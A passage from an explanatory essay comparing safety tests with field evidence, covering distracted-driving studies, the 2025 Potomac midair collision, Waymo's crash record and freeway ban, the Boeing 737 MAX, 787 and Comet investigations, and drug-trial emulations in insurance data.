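| With or without other tasks | No secondary task | 34 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.2) |
| Talking only | No secondary task | 16 | 1.2 (0.67 to 2.0) |
| Talking and doing another task | No secondary task | 18 | 7.8 (4.4 to 13.3) |
| With or without other tasks | Everyone not talking | 34 | 1.4 (0.95 to 2.0) |
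| As in the row above, without driving errors | Everyone not talking, without driving errors | 11 | 0.92 (0.45 to 1.7) |

The objection is a good one, and both ways of matching the groups bring the estimate down to a similar level. But nine of the 22 extra tasks that Young counted were part of using a phone, such as dialling, texting or reaching for it. A driver deciding whether to make a call should probably include the risk from those tasks.

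The last row is less convincing. Young removed every clip in which the driver made an error such as speeding or turning badly, on the grounds that the errors were independent of the phone call. If talking causes the errors, this removes the harm the study was meant to detect. The most common error in the talking crashes, found in 12 of the 34, was cutting a corner or turning improperly, which could plausibly result from steering with one hand. Young argued that errors tend to begin before short secondary tasks do, but acknowledged that the database doesn't record when the errors began.

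After the first correction, the data fit anything from a slightly lower risk to a doubled one. Young combined the fully corrected figure with the earlier studies to get 0.72, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.88. That interval is too narrow because it allows for chance but not for uncertainty about the corrections. IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015) found that talking significantly raised the odds of a crash once tyre strikes were excluded. But it also used driving with no secondary task as its baseline and didn't adjust for differences between drivers, so its result may be too high for the reason Young gave.

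The simulator and road results may both be right. In a simulator, the experimenter decides when the driver has to talk and makes a hazard appear during the call. Drivers on the road can wait for a quiet stretch or slow down. If talking makes a driver 50% more likely to mishandle a hazard, but drivers talk where hazards are a third rarer, the crash rate stays the same. The simulator measures the chance of failure in a given situation, while the road recordings also reflect how often that situation arises.

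There is much less dispute about handling a phone. IIHS estimated that it makes the odds of a crash about five times those of driving with no secondary task. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) compared drivers before a crash with the same drivers at other times, so that generally reckless drivers wouldn't distort the result. The AAA Foundation, which published the study, reported that tasks needing the hands and eyes nearly doubled the odds. But earlier research by IIHS and a sister organisation found that bans on phones and texting reduced phone use without reducing crashes. Drivers may have switched to hands-free calls or other distractions.

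### Near-crashes as surrogate events

Before SHRP 2, researchers had too few crashes to study. The 100-Car study followed 105 drivers for a year in 2003 and 2004 and recorded so few crashes that IIHS analysed them together with near-crashes, such as hard braking or a sudden swerve. A near-crash used in this way is a surrogate event, a frequent and milder event that researchers count in place of a rare and serious one. Like a surrogate end point in a drug trial, it may not respond to a risk in the way the real outcome does.

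The argument for near-crashes is that they begin in the same way as crashes and differ only in the last second or two. The trouble is that this last second may be exactly where distraction does its damage. Suppose attentive drivers and texting drivers each face 100 sudden hazards:

| | Near-crashes | Crashes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive drivers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Texting drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 |

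The texting drivers crash six times as often, but their combined total of crashes and near-crashes is the same as the other drivers', so a study that used only that total would show no effect. A study of near-crashes alone would make texting look slightly protective.

The way analysts find near-crashes can also distort the results. They usually search the sensor data for hard braking and swerving. In the 100-Car data, Young estimated an odds ratio of 684 for sudden or improper stopping on the road. That figure may be so high partly because a sudden stop can itself get a clip classified as a near-crash.

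Counting only crashes doesn't remove the problem, because most crashes are minor. Of the 1,465 crashes in IIHS's analysis, 42% were tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb, 41% were minor, 10% were serious enough to report to the police, and 7% were in the most severe group. When IIHS excluded the tyre strikes, the odds ratio rose for every secondary activity it examined, so distraction is evidently less strongly associated with tyre strikes than with other crashes. The analysis included no fatal crashes, so it can't show whether the association with those is stronger or weaker.

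### Flight data monitoring

Airlines have recorded their flights for much longer. They download flight recorder data from ordinary flights and search it for events such as an unusually steep descent. In the United States such a programme is called flight operations quality assurance. Because the airline knows how many flights it has made, it can calculate a rate for each event and see whether a change in training has helped.

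Airlines also send their data to a shared programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which removes identifying details and lets each airline compare itself with the others. ASIAS had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents.

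A recorder captures what the aircraft did, but often not why. It would have shown TWA Flight 514 descending too soon near Dulles, but not that the crew had misunderstood the clearance. Software also searches only for events that someone has programmed it to detect.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died.

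After the accident, analysts went back through the radar data for 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They counted how often an airliner and a helicopter had come close together:

| Distance apart | Events | Average per month | Share of take-offs and landings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 ft vertically | 15,214 | 390 | 1.6% |
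| Under 600 ft sideways and 400 ft vertically | 210 | 5.4 | 0.02% |
| Under 1,500 ft sideways and 200 ft vertically | 85 | 2.2 | 0.009% |

Many of the 15,214 encounters probably broke no rule. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by eye, and the radar data don't show when they did. The 85 encounters in the last row are more concerning because aircraft that close have little room for error.

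There were far fewer voluntary reports. Airline pilots filed about 18 a year through their companies' programmes about close calls with helicopters near the airport, and NASA's system had received only 33 since 1988. The Army's near-miss records had none. But the reports included explanations that were missing from the radar data. Pilots and controllers described helicopters flying above their permitted altitude, one controller doing two jobs, and conflicts on the approach to runway 33, where the jet was heading when it was hit.

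So the evidence existed in both forms, and there were several reasons why nobody acted on it:

- The FAA had the radar tracks but used them mainly to study the efficiency of air traffic. It hadn't used them to count close encounters.
- Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them looked mostly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision.
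- PSA had no access to the radar data. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Defence policy required one, but it had no funding.
- A group of the airport's controllers had proposed moving or removing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013. The FAA didn't do it. It also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, because its rules reserved the term "hotspot" for hazards on the ground.

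The usual measure of collision risk was misleading too. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close, and the flight recorder stores nearly all of these orders. Reagan National had 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But the system gives no orders below about 900 feet, to avoid false alarms near the ground, and the helicopters beside the airport were supposed to stay below 200 feet. The rate was low partly because it left out the most dangerous part of the approach. The system still gives milder warnings below 900 feet, but about half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to save them for this kind of analysis.

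The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. The NTSB noted that there was no standard definition of "too close", which makes it hard to compare airports, so the 15,214 encounters alone don't prove that this airport was unusually dangerous. Other evidence of danger didn't depend on comparing airports. A helicopter flying at the 200-foot limit along the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. In 13 months of radar data, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along that stretch had gone above the limit at least once.

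The FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts in March 2025 and has since used radar data to look for similar conflicts elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. It also wanted the FAA to tell pilots and operators promptly when they had been involved in one. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been triggering the airliners' orders.

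### Health records and the FDA's Sentinel system

Insurers record nearly every prescription they pay for and every diagnosis that leads to a bill, though not whether patients take the drugs. The FDA began building its Sentinel system in 2008 to use these records. Each insurer or health organisation keeps its own data and converts them to a common format. The FDA sends all of them the same program, and they return summary counts, so patients' full records never leave the organisation that holds them.

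Sentinel provides two of the numbers that voluntary reports lack. If doctors report 60 cases of jaundice after a new diabetes pill, Sentinel can count how many people filled a prescription for the pill and how many similar patients on other drugs developed jaundice.

Records of drug use are still much less complete than a driving video. They show that a patient collected a drug, but not whether the patient took it, and they omit most medicines bought without a prescription. Confounding is also a serious problem, though researchers can reduce it by designing database studies to imitate randomised trials.

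### Waymo's driverless cars

A driverless car records everything its sensors detect, and its operator knows exactly how far it has driven. Using this data, Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

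Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal road safety agency and divides the total by its mileage. It can't do the same for human drivers, because most of their cars have no comparable recorder. So it estimates their crash rate from police records and mileage in the same cities, adds an allowance for unreported crashes, and adjusts for the areas where its own cars drive most.

Critics have questioned each of these steps, and Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human rate, which makes Waymo look better. RAND's figures suggest that about three-quarters of injuries are reported. If Waymo's allowance is about that size, removing it would still leave a reduction of 76%. Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. The SHRP 2 figures suggest that drivers with no secondary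 task would have about a third fewer crashes than the average. Removing the allowance and comparing Waymo with these drivers instead would bring the reduction down to about 64%, so the main finding looks fairly robust.

The comparison is much weaker for deaths. At the average human rate, about three deaths would occur in 270 million miles, too few to measure a difference with any precision. It is also weaker for freeways, because Waymo has done most of its driving on city streets.

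On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones even after the company tried to correct the problem.

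Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that the cars hit nothing. The events therefore don't change its count of injury crashes or the 82% figure. The department was relying on surrogate events, which seems reasonable here. A car in a closed lane may meet road workers on foot, and at freeway speed it could easily kill one. When three cars with the same software make the same mistake, they are also more likely than three human drivers to share a single fault, which every other car in the fleet may have too.

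Cars with a low average injury rate can still have a dangerous fault in one situation, especially if that situation is rare. The department's order reflected this by restricting only freeway driving. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, its second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that California's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems.

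## Accident investigations that exposed faults in the tests

Waymo's mileage and crash totals give a rate, but they don't show why three of its cars drove into a closed lane. An accident investigation reconstructs a single failure, often second by second, from recorders, wreckage, maintenance records and interviews. Investigators can then compare the accident with the tests the product passed and look for a false assumption. If a test assumes that trained pilots will always respond to a fault in a certain way, one accident in which a trained crew responded differently can refute that assumption. The same accident wouldn't necessarily refute the weaker assumption that 99 crews in 100 will respond that way.

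### Investigators who can't regulate

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, which left it free to criticise the FAA, which is part of that department. The NTSB can take custody of wreckage, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify, but it can't ground an aircraft, change a rule or fine anyone. It makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but may reject.

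The board depends on manufacturers, airlines and unions for technical help, because few other people know the design well enough. Their experts help gather facts but have no part in deciding the cause. US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

International rules give the lead in an accident investigation to the country where the accident happened, and a place in the investigation to the country that designed the aircraft. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the investigations of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The NTSB took part in both and used that role to examine how Boeing and the FAA had judged the design safe.

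### What Boeing simulated

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, is a 737 with larger engines. When the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines and their housings tended to push its nose up further. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS could act on the reading of a single angle sensor. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

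The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Engineers put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots noticed the trim wheel turning, the control column getting heavier and the nose going down. Boeing said it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

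So the engineers didn't simulate a cause. In service, the cause was a sensor that wrongly showed a steep angle, and the same false reading set off other alarms. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns that the wings are about to lose lift, and messages appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Neither Boeing's simulator tests nor the written safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these alarms.

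Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and counter it at once with their normal controls. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

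A failure's class determines how rare it must be. Under the usual guidance, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. A design that let one bad sensor trigger the failure could be approved if the failure was classed as major, but not if it was classed as catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator evaluation and kept the same class.

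Boeing had some evidence against its assumptions. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond within about four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. In 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the angle sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

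### Three crews and three responses

Flight recorders captured three crews dealing with the fault. The first two flew the same aircraft on consecutive flights.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered MCAS several times, switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, then off again when the problem returned | Flew on with manual trim and landed |
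| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered MCAS with the electric trim switches more than 20 times, but not fully at the end | Crashed, killing all 189 on board |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered MCAS twice, switched off the motor with the nose still trimmed down, and apparently switched it on again shortly before impact | Crashed, killing all 157 on board |

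None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms might affect a crew's choice of procedure. The first two crews also had no way of knowing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval. An alert for disagreement between the angle sensors might have helped, but a software error that Boeing had known about since August 2017 had disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet.

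Others put more weight on training and maintenance. At a December 2019 hearing (House Transportation Committee, 2020), Sam Graves, a Republican and a pilot, pointed out that American pilots learn to handle a runaway stabiliser from memory. He thought the crews had been overwhelmed, and he placed much of the blame for the second crash on Ethiopian Airlines for putting those two pilots in the cockpit. Maintenance certainly contributed to the first crash, because the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair.

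A better-trained crew might well have survived, as the first Lion Air crew did. But Boeing sold the MAX worldwide, so its assumption had to hold for the pilots those airlines employed. The NTSB also cited a widely accepted design principle that an aircraft should limit the consequences of human error.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the signs of a faulty sensor and instructing crews to switch off the trim motor for the rest of the flight. On 3 December, FAA engineers finished estimating how many crashes and deaths would occur if nobody fixed MCAS. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. An estimate above 0.02 crashes requires at least a directive,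 which the FAA had already issued.

The engineers assumed the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft, and FlightGlobal reports that they expected 1% of crews not to follow the directive successfully. The committee's report gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, so the FAA was predicting about one crash every two years.

The FAA's estimate of 15.4 crashes was a weaker reason to ground the MAX than it sounds, because it assumed the aircraft would fly for 30 years without a repair. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, the estimate works out to one crash for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet was still small, growing from about 240 to 387 between the two crashes, so on the FAA's figures the chance of another crash before July was only 2 or 3%.

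That result depends heavily on the assumption about crews. By December the FAA could have known of two crews that had met the fault, one of which had crashed. That record doesn't justify assuming that half of all crews would fail, because the crash revealed the fault and the directive had since told pilots what to do. But assuming that one crew in ten would fail would have been at least as easy to defend as one in 100, and it would have raised the chance of a crash before July to more than one in five. The second crash came after a little over four months, a period for which the FAA's figures implied a risk of about 1%.

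It isn't clear how the engineers chose 1%. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once used the same figure for a different aircraft problem. He asked several FAA pilots, got hugely varying answers and picked one in 100 as reasonable. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) reviewed the FAA's method at Congress's request. The Columbian reports that the review recommended accounting for uncertainty in such inputs and measuring how crews actually perform, and that the FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the reviewers.

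### Why the aircraft kept flying

At the hearing, FAA administrator Steve Dickson, who had not been at the agency at the time, explained its decision by saying that the FAA hadn't yet known the root cause of the crash and that flight data also suggested problems with maintenance and the crew's performance. Aerospace America (2019) reports that he considered the directive "immediate aggressive action". According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, an FAA spokesman said such estimates tend to overstate the risk because they use conservative assumptions.

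Boeing regarded the trained pilot as part of the system. In November 2018, its officials told American Airlines pilots that the procedure for a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever the cause, and that new software might take about six weeks. The FAA removed the name MCAS from a draft of its directive for a similar reason. It wanted pilots to recognise the runaway and stop it, and feared that a name missing from their manuals would confuse them.

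The committee's Democratic chair, Peter DeFazio, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives. In its report, the committee also challenged Dickson's point about the root cause. Dickson later acknowledged in written answers that, after the first crash, the agency knew a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. As late as February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". Graves and another senior Republican were less critical. They thought that officials had followed the certification process but that its assumptions needed review, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*.

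The FAA's strongest argument is that the estimated risk before the repair was low, and repeating the figure of 15 crashes, as the committee's report does, doesn't really rebut it. But the directive and the estimate both relied on crews responding as Boeing had assumed, shortly after a crew had failed to do so. According to HSToday, a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had followed its procedures after the crashes but lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations.

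After the second crash, some FAA engineers in Seattle wanted to ground the MAX immediately. One made a preliminary estimate that the chance of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, according to the Associated Press article *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). Senior officials waited for better data and grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the crash, when satellite tracking and wreckage linked the two accidents.

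The FAA (2020) then required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it. The review also found an extremely unlikely computer fault that would likewise have required pilots to respond quickly. The fault had not caused either crash, and Boeing added a monitor to stop it.

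### The Boeing 787 battery

The 787's lithium-ion batteries have eight cells each. A short circuit inside one cell can overheat it, and the heat can spread to other cells. During development, engineers drove a nail into a cell to cause a short. That cell gave off smoke, but the others didn't, and nothing caught fire. Boeing concluded that overheating from a short wouldn't spread between cells, and estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

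On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, smoke from a battery forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Airlines had flown the 787 for fewer than 100,000 hours, so the expected number of smoke events was at most 0.01. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more would have been about one in 20,000.

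The count alone showed that the estimate was wrong, but investigators had to explain why. Japan's safety board found that the development tests hadn't properly reproduced how the battery was installed in the aircraft, so they understated the effects of a short circuit. The NTSB faulted Boeing for not designing the battery to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit in one cell, and faulted the FAA for missing this flaw during certification.

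Neither board established what had started the shorts. Boeing added insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside, and the FAA let the 787 fly again after about three months. At the 2019 hearing, DeFazio said a safety specialist had asked for such a box before certification and been overruled. When a cell failed in another Japan Airlines 787 in January 2014, the damage didn't spread through the battery. This suggests that engineers can make a failure much less dangerous without knowing what starts it, though one event is limited evidence.

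### The de Havilland Comet

In 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Its cabin expanded slightly under pressure on every flight, and repeated stretching can crack metal, a process known as fatigue. De Havilland tested for this by repeatedly pressurising a section of fuselage, which lasted about 18,000 cycles before it failed.

In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights. In April another broke up near Naples after about 900. The two crashes killed 56 people. Government engineers at Farnborough then put a third Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin split open after about 1,830 simulated flights, on top of about 1,230 real ones. The total of roughly 3,060 was a sixth of what the test section had survived.

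The difference most likely arose because de Havilland had already used its test section for strength tests at up to twice normal pressure. These tests permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows and other openings, where the stress was greatest. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched areas, which made it harder for cracks to form and grow in later cycles. Airlines' Comets had never been through this treatment. Fatigue life also varies a good deal between apparently identical pieces of metal, so a single section would have been weak evidence anyway.

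### Three kinds of fault in a test

| Fault | Example | What might have revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simulation left out the cause | Boeing moved the MAX's stabiliser without the sensor failure and its alarms | Failing the sensor in the simulator |
| The specimen or its set-up was unrepresentative | An earlier test had strengthened the Comet's fuselage section; engineers tested the 787's battery without reproducing its installation | Testing a fuselage straight from the production line; testing the battery as installed |
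| Testers had the wrong model of the user | Boeing expected prompt, correct responses from MAX crews | Giving ordinary airline crews the failure without warning |

Repeating the same tests would not have exposed any of these faults. A thousand more runs in Boeing's simulator would only have shown more precisely how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser when no alarms are sounding.

The MAX appears twice in the table because correcting one fault would not necessarily have corrected the other. If Boeing had simulated the failed sensor but used only test pilots who were expecting a stabiliser problem, the pilots might still have responded in time, and the test might have missed the danger. Early airbag tests used an unrepresentative dummy and also relied on a wrong assumption about where children would sit. Volkswagen's software fits none of the rows because it changed the car's behaviour whenever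 it detected a test.

A known type of fault can still recur. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the simulators airlines use to train MAX pilots didn't adequately represent an engine device that can let smoke into the cockpit, or the smoke itself.

### Few cases, hindsight and no rate

Investigators often have only one or two accidents to work from, and their first explanation may be wrong. After the crash near Elba, much of the wreckage was still on the seabed. Engineers suspected several causes, including fire, and made dozens of changes to the Comets. The aircraft returned to service on 23 March 1954, and the crash near Naples came 16 days later. None of the changes had dealt with metal fatigue in the cabin.

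Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers on any large aircraft project raise thousands of questions, and most turn out not to matter. To judge whether Boeing should have acted on the employee's 2016 question about a faulty sensor, an investigator would need to know how many similar questions its engineers raised and how they dealt with them. Boeing's failure to act on the test pilot's ten-second response is harder to excuse, because that measurement contradicted an assumption in the safety assessment.

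An investigation also cannot measure how common a fault is. The three recorded flights show what a false sensor reading can do, but not how often sensors fail or how many crews would cope with a failure. The FAA's engineers needed both numbers for their estimate and had to get them elsewhere.

Investigators also mainly study failures that end in accidents. The first Lion Air crew encountered the same fault as the crew that died the next day, and the flight recorder captured all of it. But the first crew landed safely and reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to an engineer, and the aircraft took off again with the faulty sensor still in place.

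## Tests and field records compared on the same question

An accident investigation can show that one test gave a wrong answer, but not how often tests and field evidence disagree. To estimate that, researchers need to compare the two on many questions. Medicine has the most questions with both kinds of evidence, because insurers keep recording what happens to patients long after a drug's trials end.

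### Thirty-two drug trials imitated in insurance records

In a project called RCT-DUPLICATE, which the FDA funded, researchers led from Harvard took 32 randomised trials and tried to get the same answers from American insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, published the results in 2023. One of the trials, LEADER, had compared the diabetes drug liraglutide with a placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Imitating a trial like this went roughly as follows:

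1. The researchers translated the trial's entry rules, treatments and outcomes into codes that appear in insurance claims.
2. They found patients who had just started the drug. Nobody gets a placebo in ordinary care, so for comparison they used patients who had just started another drug that shouldn't affect the outcome.
3. They matched patients in the two groups on a propensity score, which is the estimated chance that a patient with given characteristics would receive the drug. The score drew on more than 100 characteristics.
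4. They checked that the matched groups were large enough and similar enough, without looking at how patients on each drug had fared.
5. They registered the full protocol publicly, and only then compared the outcomes.

The trial found a hazard ratio of 0.87, meaning that at any given time patients on liraglutide had these events at 0.87 times the rate of patients on placebo. In the claims data, the ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after. Doctors had evidently been giving liraglutide to healthier patients, and matching removed most of the resulting error.

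Wang and Schneeweiss compared all the pairs in several ways:

| | All 32 trials | 16 copied closely | 16 copied less closely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

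These figures come from close to a best case. The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main entry rules could be identified in claims data, and dropped candidates if it couldn't find enough patients or balance the groups. It also defined "copied closely" after the studies were done, so the 0.93 is promising but needed checking on other data. The overall correlation is fragile too, since removing one or two unusual pairs moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

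A high correlation can also hide large errors in single cases. The database results matched the trials' on average, but a database ratio could easily be anywhere from about 0.68 to 1.48 times the trial's. If a trial found that a drug cut heart attacks by 20%, the database study imitating it might have shown anything from a 46% cut to an 18% increase. Some of that spread comes from chance in the trials themselves.

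### Why some pairs disagreed

In several pairs, the trial and the database study addressed different questions. The results differed most for IMPACT, a trial of a three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease. The trial found 15% fewer flare-ups than with a two-drug inhaler, while the claims database showed 13% more. About 38% of the trial's patients had already been taking all three kinds of drug, and those assigned to the two-drug inhaler had to stop taking one. The trial therefore partly measured the harm of withdrawing a treatment that worked, which doctors don't normally do.

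Other trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record individual drugs. The imitations could begin only when patients filled a prescription after discharge, so they missed any benefit in the first days. In three trials of drugs that take a long time to work, patients stayed on treatment for two or three years, but patients in ordinary care often stopped within 4 to 18 months, before much of the benefit could appear.

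Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, tested how much these three differences mattered in 29 of the pairs. They used an index that equals 1 when chance alone could explain the disagreements. It was 1.90 for the raw results and almost exactly 1 after they adjusted for the three differences. This is weaker evidence than such a close fit would usually be, because they chose this combination of features from 1,024 possible ones, and with only 29 pairs some combination was likely to fit well.

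Some disagreements between trials and insurance claims look like ordinary confounding. The SAVOR trial found that a new diabetes drug had no effect on heart disease and strokes (a hazard ratio of 1.00), but the claims suggested a 19% reduction. The claims analysis compared patients on the new drug with patients on a much cheaper, older one. The patients on the new drug were probably richer, and claims contain little information about income.

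A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has since collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and imitation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs that met the same definition of close copying. This supports the earlier finding that closer copies agree better with the trials, though agreement was weaker in this less selected group. One imitation used records in which 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and got a clearly different result.

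The review gives less support to the idea that known design differences explain nearly all the variation between pairs, since a model built from a similar list of features accounted for only about 10% of it. Studies based on insurance claims also gave ratios about 11% lower on average than the trials did, which usually makes a treatment look better than it is. Healthier or richer patients getting the newer drug would produce that pattern.

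### Predicting trials that hadn't finished

In nearly all of these comparisons, the researchers already knew what the trial had found. Registering a protocol limits how much this knowledge can influence them but doesn't rule out that influence. In *Time to rename target trials, 'observational studies'*, the physician Prasad compares this to predicting yesterday's football result, and wants researchers to forecast trials still under way. There is some reason to suspect such influence. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 16 comparisons in which the database studies came out before the trials and markedly overestimated how much treatments reduced deaths.

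The RCT-DUPLICATE team has made such forecasts for seven trials. Six now have results, which Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, presented in April:

| Trial | Forecast from records (95% interval) | Trial result (95% interval) | Could the gap be chance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAROLINA | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05) | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) | Yes |
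| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) | Yes |
| SEPRA | 1.30 (1.16 to 1.44) | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) | Yes |
| SOUL | 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | Yes |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) | Barely not |
| GRADE | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.17) | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) | No |

Four out of six is similar to the rate for the completed trials, so knowing the answers probably wasn't the main reason for the earlier agreement. But six trials is a small sample, and PRONOUNCE, which stopped early, has such a wide interval that almost any forecast would have agreed with it. SOUL is the most impressive success, because the ratio in the records was 0.54 before matching.

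Prasad complains in *Target trials are a failed methodology* that database studies agree with trials only 60 to 80% of the time, when a coin flip would agree 50% of the time and a trustworthy method needs nearly 100%. Nearly 100% is too strict, because trials don't agree with each other that often. Two nearly identical trials of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, for example, produced ratios of 0.68 and 1.12. If two equally large studies measured the same effect without bias, the estimate from one would fall inside the other's 95% interval only 83% of the time. If the database study was much larger than the trial, the figure would approach 95%. RCT-DUPLICATE's 66% should be judged against that range.

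Prasad is right, though, that a reader who sees only a database study can't tell whether it is wrong. Prasad cites one that found statins protected against dementia, but a trial of about 9,000 people contradicted that finding within days. The trial was probably STAREE, which gave 9,971 people aged 70 or over a statin or a placebo (Reshef 2026, *Should adults over 70 take statins?*). STAREE did find that statins reduced major cardiovascular events, from 8.3% to 6%. People in the early stages of dementia may be less likely to start or keep taking a preventive drug, and that alone could make statins seem to protect against dementia.

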